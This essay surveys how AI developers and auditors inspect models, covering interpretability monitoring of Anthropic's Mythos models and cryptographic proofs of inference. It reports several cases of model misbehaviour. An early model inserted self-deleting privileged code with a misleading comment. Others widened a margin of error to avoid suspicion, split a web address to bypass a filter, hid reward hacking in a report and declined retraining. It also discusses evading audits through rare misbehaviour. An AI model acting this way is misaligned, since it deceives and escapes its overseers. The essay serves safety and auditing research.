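Much of the inspection used transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into an assistant. For much of this stage, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each transcript records one attempt.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. They chose in advance which concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness (recognising that a situation is a test) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated program produced contrasting pairs of texts for each concept, and the researchers used these pairs to find the matching features.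 They later added features that stood out in individual transcripts.

The researchers periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each chosen feature. They flagged a transcript if this value fell in the top 1% for a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts so that the researchers could discard groups with an innocent explanation, such as a story in which a character lies. People read only the most concerning groups.

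If the sampled transcripts resemble the calibration set, the 1% threshold limits false alarms to about one in a hundred transcripts for each feature. A certificate would have to bound the number of misses, which the threshold does not control. Measuring the miss rate requires transcripts already known to contain the problem, and nobody has these for a problem that hasn't been observed yet.

The inspection found faults. In one case, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code into a configuration file that ran with higher privileges. It made the code delete itself afterwards and added a comment with a plausible reason for the deletion. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time, which suggests that the stated reason was incomplete. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

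In another case, Anthropic drew a conclusion from features that were not active. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, but no worrying features were active while the model was writing the search. Anthropic took this as a sign that the broad search was an accident. That may well be right, but a dictionary of one layer can lack the relevant feature, so the absence of active features is weaker evidence than an active feature would be.

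An active feature is also hard to interpret. When the researchers strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model was searching for passwords, the model usually stopped and refused to continue. When they weakened the feature, the model never considered searching for passwords and did the task by ordinary means. In some other situations, moderately strengthening such a feature made misbehaviour more likely. An auditor can therefore infer from a high reading that a concept is present, but not whether it makes the act more or less likely.

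The researchers did this work on several early versions of the model. Because circuits can change during training, as they did in the Pythia runs, findings about an early version may not hold for the version Anthropic released.

### Every transcript from most of Mythos 5's post-training

For Mythos 5, Anthropic switched from dictionary features to probes for its large-scale monitoring. One way to build a probe is to run the model on two texts that differ only in the concept of interest, such as a statement that the assistant is writing code and the same statement plus a note that somebody will grade the code. The difference between the two activations is a direction, and the probe measures how closely later activations point the same way. This takes very little computation compared with running the model, so a developer can apply the probe everywhere.

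Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that researchers ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. The probes covered areas of concern chosen in advance, including dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness. At each later stage, the researchers examined a smaller selection.

| Stage | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Every transcript during most of post-training | Concepts without a probe, and the rest of post-training |
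| Filtering by Claude | The transcripts with the highest probe scores | Transcripts with ordinary scores |
| Investigation by Claude, using descriptions of activations | Concerning transcripts from the filter, and misaligned ones from other sources | All other transcripts |
| Manual review | The most concerning cases | Cases that Claude ranked as less serious |

Only the probes had complete coverage, and they covered a set of transcripts, not the model. A mechanism that stayed inactive throughout post-training, such as a backdoor triggered by a phrase that never came up, would have left no trace in any of these stages. The filter is a second weak point because people never see what it discards. If the Claude model filtering the transcripts has the same blind spots as the model under audit, adding more transcripts will not help.

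A probe's name does not reliably indicate what it will catch. A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking, in which the model found the finished solution in a project's history, used it, and did not mention this in its report. Probes for a fixed list of concepts can therefore catch problems that are not on the list, but an auditor cannot count on this.

Anthropic never used probe scores directly as a training signal, although it sometimes fixed problems in training that the monitoring had revealed. Rewarding a low score could have taught the model to misbehave in ways the probe does not detect.

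### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance. To find out what else an activation contains, the investigating model mainly used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and trained them for three Claude models.

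An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to work out the original activation, producing an estimate ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

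1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. Copies of the original model at first write nonsense about activations, so the researchers first train both parts on summaries of text. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still lose 20% to 40% of the variance.

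The reward doesn't require a description to be true. Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, and a false detail can lead to one. For example, an NLA given a text about a historical dynasty may name a king the text never mentions, probably because the activations for any king of that dynasty are similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such invented details usually fit the theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

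The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then switched to a rhyme about a mouse or a house.

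NLAs have also helped researchers find faults that they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested automated auditors on a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned, so the root cause was already known. Auditors with an NLA found it more often than those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data. This is evidence that NLAs help find one kind of planted fault, but the test did not measure how often they detect faults that arise on their own.

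### What the descriptions added for Mythos 5

In one test, Mythos 5 was told not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into pieces that the filter would not recognise. The NLA described this as a trick to bypass the filter. In another case, the model gave up an exhaustive search after one step. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a budget about to run out, although 2.43 million tokens remained.

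Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate and does not treat their output as a reliable reading of the model's thoughts. An NLA description shows at most that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about that concept or acting on it. When an auditor asked Mythos 5 to consent to retraining, the model calmly declined and ruled out sabotage, but the NLA descriptions mentioned weighing sabotage. The conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the NLA might have produced those words even if the model had no inclination toward sabotage.

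The researchers compared methods for studying grader awareness, the model's recognition during training that something will score its work. They had the NLA describe 50 random tokens from each transcript and had Claude judge the descriptions. Grader awareness was common in some programming tasks and rose during training. Probes supported this result, but the researchers could not measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders. They suspect that the autoencoders lacked the relevant features or that their way of interpreting features was inadequate. An auditor using only sparse autoencoders could have concluded that the model had no grader awareness.

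Reading 50 tokens is enough to detect a persistent theme but will often miss a brief one. If a concept is present at 1% of a transcript's tokens, a sample of 50 misses it about 60% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. Limiting computation is a likely reason for sampling. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes, so if each description is 150 tokens long, describing every token takes roughly 150 times as much computation as writing the transcript did.

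### When the model recognises a test

Much of the evidence in these audits comes from artificial scenarios, which are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a verbalizer to describe the activation at the start of each of the model's turns. In the automated audits, 7.6% of turns showed evaluation awareness and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The model usually did not mention this awareness. In 465 transcripts of real programming work inside the company, seven of about 2,700 turns showed evaluation awareness.

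Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 using probes, NLA descriptions of 300 tokens per transcript, and direct questions to the model. All three methods found high rates of awareness in the audits, but they often disagreed about individual transcripts. Anthropic also suppressed the activations associated with evaluation and saw generally limited changes in behaviour. This suppression test is more useful than a count of aware transcripts because it tests whether awareness affects behaviour.

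The approach changed again for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools now reviews every transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted turns rather than transcripts.

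The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is serious for anyone who wants a guarantee, because a long run of clean audits bounds the failure rate only for situations that the model treats the same way as those audits.

A model could also evade an audit by misbehaving so rarely that a sample would probably miss it. Anthropic tested for this ability by asking models to take a harmless action 1% of the time, which should produce about 40 cases in 4,000 trials. Mythos Preview produced none without help, two when the prompt contained a random identifier, and 18 when the prompt suggested a way to generate randomness. This suggests that the model could not reliably act at a chosen low rate by itself, unless it was hiding the ability.

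### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor can narrow the search by inspecting only what changed between the pretrained and finished versions of a model. For Mythos Preview, the researchers took transcripts of misbehaviour, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both versions continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common in the finished model, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common. The comparison is imperfect because the finished model had written the beginning of each transcript, and the pretrained model may have continued in the same style.

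The internal changes were harder to interpret. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, so a rise in its activation did not explain a rise in misbehaviour. Anthropic sometimes had more success searching the training data for phrases typical of the misbehaviour.

Even a perfect comparison would certify only that post-training had added nothing harmful. The auditor would still need separate evidence that the pretrained model was safe. Many of Mythos Preview's destructive behaviours were already present before post-training.

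### Conclusions stated as likelihoods

In April, Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned models to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. In June, it called the risk low and said it remained "fairly confident" in its ability to test Mythos 5 for major alignment problems. Neither statement is a certificate, because Anthropic did not state the probability that its audit would reach the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

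Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument as a series of claims. It calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of the actual training, and the alignment assessment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

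Weak arguments can combine into a strong one if they are unlikely to fail together. If four arguments each had a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong only 0.16% of the time. If they all depended on the same mistaken assumption, the figure could be close to 20%. One such mistake could be underestimating how common evaluation awareness is, a possibility Anthropic lists among its limitations.

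Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. But he calls Anthropic's risk assessments in general "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He adds that this usually leads to good decisions.

### The case for evidence without a guarantee

In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. A scan known to catch 99% of dangerous models, for example, could support a certificate because it would wrongly pass only 1% of them.

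In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and proposed judging methods by how much they help with measurable safety-related tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a similar change across the field, after earlier methods generally failed to beat simpler ones at useful work such as detecting lies.

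The Mythos audits give this view some support. They found concealment that was not evident in the model's own words, and the same tools led Anthropic to faulty training data that it could correct. Showing that such a problem exists does not require a complete list of features. An inspection that caught only 30% of the serious faults missed by other tests would still be worth doing.

Nobody knows whether the true figure is 30% or 3%. A developer who overestimates it may rely on a clean inspection to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Planting faults and counting how many the auditors find gives a partial answer, but natural faults may be harder to find.

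### What outsiders can inspect

Outside auditors have had much less to work with. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release using API access, which lets a tester send inputs and receive outputs, and some information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The assessment concerned the model's ability to do AI research, not hidden objectives. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A separate METR assessment drew on much more internal information, but it examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

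Researchers cannot repeat the inspections in the system cards with API access alone. Probes and NLAs both need the model's activations, and an NLA also starts from a copy of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can test the method on those models, but they cannot check its results on Claude.

Comparisons between developers have the same limit. Anthropic's report that Mythos 5 behaves better than other companies' models rests on behavioural tests. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Eshra and colleagues discussed, also estimates misbehaviour from a model's responses. For evidence from inside a Mythos model, the public depends on Anthropic's account of which transcripts it read, what its instruments showed and which cases it set aside.

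## Spot checks on a proof supplied by the developer

An outside auditor could rely less on a developer's account if the developer also had to supply a proof. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding it, and in some formats the auditor can check it by reading a few randomly chosen parts.

### Freivalds' test

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose a developer claims that A times B is C. The auditor picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, calculates Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If the claim is true, the two always match.

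For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the developer claims that the second row is (10, 9). The auditor is equally likely to pick any of four vectors.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Yes |
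| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Yes |

Each round catches any error in C with probability at least one half, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short argument for this. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Suppose every entry of r except the kth is fixed. Switching the kth entry from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of Dr by a nonzero amount, so at least one of the two choices makes that entry nonzero and exposes the error. Twenty independent rounds all miss the error with probability at most 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576.

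Ordinary multiplication of two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, while each round of the test takes about 3n². If n is 10,000, twenty rounds take 6 billion steps instead of a trillion. But *Maverick* (2026) points out that the test saves nothing when multiplying a matrix by a single vector, because the check then takes as many steps as the calculation. This is the usual operation when a language model writes one token at a time for one user.

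The test reduces the auditor's computation, but the auditor still has to read every entry of A, B and C. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret can publish a commitment, a short fingerprint that in practice fits only those weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains that a commitment alone does not let the auditor multiply the hidden weights by a random vector r. The developer must also fix C before learning r, because a developer who knows r can easily construct a wrong C that passes the test.

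### Spreading an error through a proof

An ordinary proof may contain only one mistake, so a reader who checks random lines is like an auditor looking for one harmful component. The survey *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* illustrates this with formulas made of many conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. A proof that all the conditions can hold at once is a list of values for the variables, and a reader can check one condition by looking at three values. But for some formulas whose conditions cannot all hold, a list can satisfy all but one of the n conditions, so checking one at random finds the fault with probability only 1/n.

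The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, first proved in 1992, removes this dependence on n. A computer can rewrite any proof of this kind so that a fixed number of random reads has a fixed chance of exposing a false claim, however long the proof is. Håstad later showed that reading three bits is enough to expose a false claim with a probability of almost one half. About twenty such checks, or 60 bits, reduce the probability of accepting a false claim to roughly one in a million.

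The new format encodes the proof as a polynomial. Suppose the proof consists of the two numbers 0 and 1. We treat them as the heights of a straight line at x = 0 and x = 1, which gives the line y = x. We then write down the line's height at 101 points, keeping only remainders after division by 101. If a mistake changes the second number to 0, the line becomes y = 0, and the heights differ at 100 of the 101 points. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Combine Two Beautiful Proof Methods* (2024) compares this to spreading a small dollop of jam over a whole slice of toast.

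The auditor must also check that the encoded proof is valid. Moshkovitz, in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem*, shows how to reduce this to checking that a certain polynomial p adds up to 0 over n points. Reading p at all n points would defeat the purpose, so the developer also writes down tables of partial sums. Each point has m coordinates, and each coordinate takes h values, so n = h^m. The first table, S₁, gives the sum for each value of the first coordinate, the second table, S₂, fixes two coordinates, and so on up to p itself. The auditor then goes through these steps:

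1. Check that the h values of S₁ add up to 0.
2. Pick a random first coordinate r₁, not necessarily one of the h values, and check that S₁(r₁) equals the sum of the h matching values in S₂.
3. Continue one coordinate at a time, ending with a single value of p at a random point.

If the true total is not 0, at least one table is inconsistent with the next. Both sides of the failed equation are low-degree polynomials, so they differ at almost every point, and checking the equation at a random point will almost certainly expose the inconsistency. The auditor separately checks that the tables are close to low-degree polynomials by reading values along a random line, as the linearity test does for linear functions. With h = 10 and m = 6, there are a million points, and Moshkovitz's formula gives 79 reads. Repeating the construction reduces the number of reads further, until it no longer depends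 on n.

The drawback is a longer proof. By an optimistic estimate in the survey, Håstad's format lengthens a proof of length n to about n to the power of a million. Even for n = 10, that is a 1 followed by a million zeros. Later formats multiply the length only by a power of log n, but they require more reads.

The developer must also commit to the whole proof before the auditor chooses where to look. Otherwise the developer could make up consistent answers to each question. In 1992, Kilian showed how to enforce this with hash functions, which produce the fingerprints used in commitments. The guarantee then holds only against a developer who lacks the computing power to find two proofs with the same fingerprint.

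### Reading only part of the network

An auditor checking a probabilistically checkable proof reads only a small part of the proof but still reads the whole claim, which for a neural network includes its weights. In *Interactive proofs of proximity*, Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013) studied how an auditor could avoid reading the whole claim as well. In their setting, the auditor can look up any entry in a file and exchange messages with an untrusted developer who knows the whole file.

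Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, defines the guarantee by adding a helper, here the developer, to property testing. The auditor has the same error limits as a property tester. Within those limits, the auditor is required to accept a file with the property only when the developer follows the protocol, but must reject a file that is ε-far from the property whatever the developer does and however much computing power the developer has.

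In the simplest protocol, the developer sends the auditor a copy of the file. The auditor checks that the copy has the property and compares it with the real file in about 3/ε random places. If the real file is ε-far from the property, it differs from any copy that has the property in more than a fraction ε of places, so the comparison finds a difference about 95% of the time. The auditor reads very little of the real file but still has to check the whole copy, which is just as long.

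Rothblum and colleagues proved that about √n lookups and √n bits of messages are enough to check a property of an n-bit file. Their theorem covers every property in the class NC, which roughly means every property that a computer with many processors can decide very quickly by reading the complete file. *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead* (Rothblum and Rothblum, 2026) improved the trade-off between lookups and messages. For any t, the developer can send about t bits while the auditor makes about 1/ε + n/t lookups, ignoring powers of log n. Under a reasonable cryptographic assumption, no protocol can do much better for all of these properties.

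For a file of a trillion bits, √n is a million, but the missing factors could take away much of the saving. A factor of (log₂ n)³, for example, is about 63,000 here and would raise the lookups to about 6% of the file.

The protocol builds on one by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *Delegating computation*, which lets a client check a server's calculation in little more time than it takes to read the input. The calculation that decides the property is arranged in layers, with the file at the bottom and the answer at the top, and each layer has a polynomial encoding. The developer and auditor reduce a claim about the top layer to a claim about the value of the next layer's encoding at one random point, and repeat this down to the file. The auditor then only has to check that the file's encoding has the claimed value at one point.

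Changing one bit of the file would change its encoding almost everywhere, but computing even one value of the encoding requires the whole file. So the auditor has the developer make claims about the encoding at many points at once, enough that no file close to the real one could satisfy them all by luck without having the property. A second protocol then checks these claims with a few lookups, but it can detect a failure only if the real file is far from satisfying them.

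Passing this check again shows only that the file is close to having the property. The encoding spreads errors through the proof but not through the network's file, where one harmful weight is still a single entry. Any such check needs at least about 1/ε lookups, so detecting a single wrong entry would require reading nearly the whole file. A network with one harmful node among 10,000 could pass, just as it passed the weight tester.

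The theorem also does not appear to cover the property "always outputs 0", because deciding whether a network has it is NP-hard even with all the weights. It does cover simpler properties, such as giving the right answers on a fixed list of test inputs. But the auditor would learn only that the weights are close to those of a network that passes the test, and changing a few weights can change a network's output on almost every input.

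### Interactive proofs about learned models

Other protocols treat the model as a function to run and don't require access to its weights. As *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) recounts, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff asked in 2021 how somebody could check the results of an untrusted learner. The developer supplies a model h and claims that no other model of a certain kind would do much better. If L is the error rate, the claim is

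L(h) ≤ α · (lowest L of any model of this kind) + ε

In one version, the auditor has only random labelled examples, while the developer can obtain a label for any input. The auditor asks the developer for many labels, choosing the inputs so that it can check some of the answers against its own examples. The developer doesn't know which answers the auditor can check, so it can't lie without risking being caught. The certificate covers the average error rate, which a rare but dangerous failure barely changes.

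Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study claims about how often a model does something, such as giving a harmful response. Suppose a developer claims a rate of 2% when the true rate is 3%. The auditor chooses 10,000 random inputs, and the developer reports whether the response to each is harmful. About 300 are, so the developer must report roughly 100 of them as harmless to support the claim. If the auditor evaluates 300 of the 10,000 responses at random, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. For a gap of g between the claimed and true rates, the developer evaluates on the order of 1/g² responses and the auditor on the order of 1/g.

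This matters most when people have to judge the responses, but people may disagree. The protocols by Couteau and colleagues still work when the gap g is more than twice the average difference between the developer's and auditor's judgements. If their judges disagree on 2% of responses, g must exceed four percentage points.

When a public program generates the test inputs, a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model can choose which ones to use. The developer then evaluates the responses once, and any number of auditors can check the claim. But artificial inputs may not resemble real use. Testing on inputs from real use requires collecting on the order of 1/g² of them, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can reduce that number in general.

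The developer's help saves the auditor almost no work when the claim is that something never happens. If the developer reports that every response is harmless but a fraction p are harmful, only a fraction p of the reports are false. The auditor needs about 3/p spot checks to find a false report, the same number as without the developer's help.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a similar limit for calculations that repeatedly consult a human expert, such as deciding whether an AI-written contract is acceptable from judgements about its passages. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no interactive proof can reduce the number of consultations for every such calculation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the auditor has to check all of them.

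Chen and colleagues assume that the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the judgements change. Their most efficient protocol then requires the auditor to make on the order of 1/ε consultations, which is in the hundreds for ε = 1%, even if the calculation uses a million judgements. The assumption is reasonable for a majority vote, but not for a rule that rejects any contract with a dangerous clause, because changing one judgement can change the result.

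### Proving which model produced an output

An audit is of little use if the developer then gives users a different model. A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a model with committed weights produced a particular output. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) lists what the proof must establish for each matrix multiplication: the input comes from the previous step, the product is correct, and the weights match the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights, so the auditor reads none of them. The claim is still exact, because changing even one weight changes the commitment, but the guarantee normally holds only against a developer with limited computing power.

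These proofs were very slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) calls two systems impractical for everyday use, since proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested one of these systems, zkLLM, on a smaller model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a developer trained a model, also reports times for proving that a model processed a text correctly.

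| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen et al. (2025), a general-purpose compiler | LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds | One token |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 803 seconds | One run of the model |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds | One run of the model |
| zkLLMPoT | Four models, 1 to 2 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | 512 tokens |
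| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds | 512 tokens |

The tests differ in how much text and which operations they cover, so the comparison is rough. Proving time need not grow in proportion to model size. In the tests of zkLLMPoT, a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times as long. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. For the 7-billion-weight model, zkLLM's proof took 2.36 seconds to check and was only 183 kilobytes long. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer so that many computers can work on them at once.

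Other systems save time by proving only a random part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample*, which covers models from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion weights, has the developer commit to the calculation and then prove randomly chosen chunks. *Towards Verifiable AI* has the developer commit to every activation and reveal a sample, which takes milliseconds to produce and check. These systems lack the encoding that spreads an error throughout a probabilistically checkable proof, so a sample can miss an error. If a developer falsifies one chunk out of 80 and the auditor demands proofs of eight, the chance of catching it is 10%.

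### A correct calculation is not a safe model

A valid proof of inference shows that an output came from a particular model, even if the output is harmful. If one of the date-triggered models that Hubinger and colleagues trained wrote vulnerable code, the proof would show only that the code came from that model.

| Claim | What somebody has to prove | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation is correct | These weights, run on this input, give this output | The output may be harmful |
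| The model meets a specification | On every input in a stated set, the output satisfies a stated condition | The set or the condition may leave out the harm |
| The model is safe | Both of the above, for a specification that covers every relevant harm | Nobody has such a specification for a large language model |

A developer could move from the first claim to the second by running a neural-network verifier such as α,β-CROWN and proving cryptographically that it ran correctly and proved the specification. The auditor would not have to repeat the run or see the weights. But this works only for networks that the verifier can handle, and producing the cryptographic proof requires extra computation from the developer.

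A probabilistically checkable proof is a rewritten version of a proof that the developer already has. None of these methods finds the original proof that a network is safe, and finding one can be extremely hard even with all the weights. Computer scientists expect that some networks never output class 1 even though no short proof of this exists.

When there is no short written proof, an auditor can use an interactive proof instead. The number of inputs that give class 1 is a sum over all possible inputs, so an auditor who has the weights can check that this number is 0 with partial sums like those in Moshkovitz's construction. Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can handle an even wider range of claims. But the developer has to calculate the partial sums, which in general means running the network on every input, or about 10^30 runs for 100 input bits.

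An auditor or regulator also has to set the specification before the proof begins, because a developer who chooses it can pick one that the model already meets. Couteau and colleagues note that a developer can manipulate an evaluation through the choice of data and measures, even if every calculation is correct.
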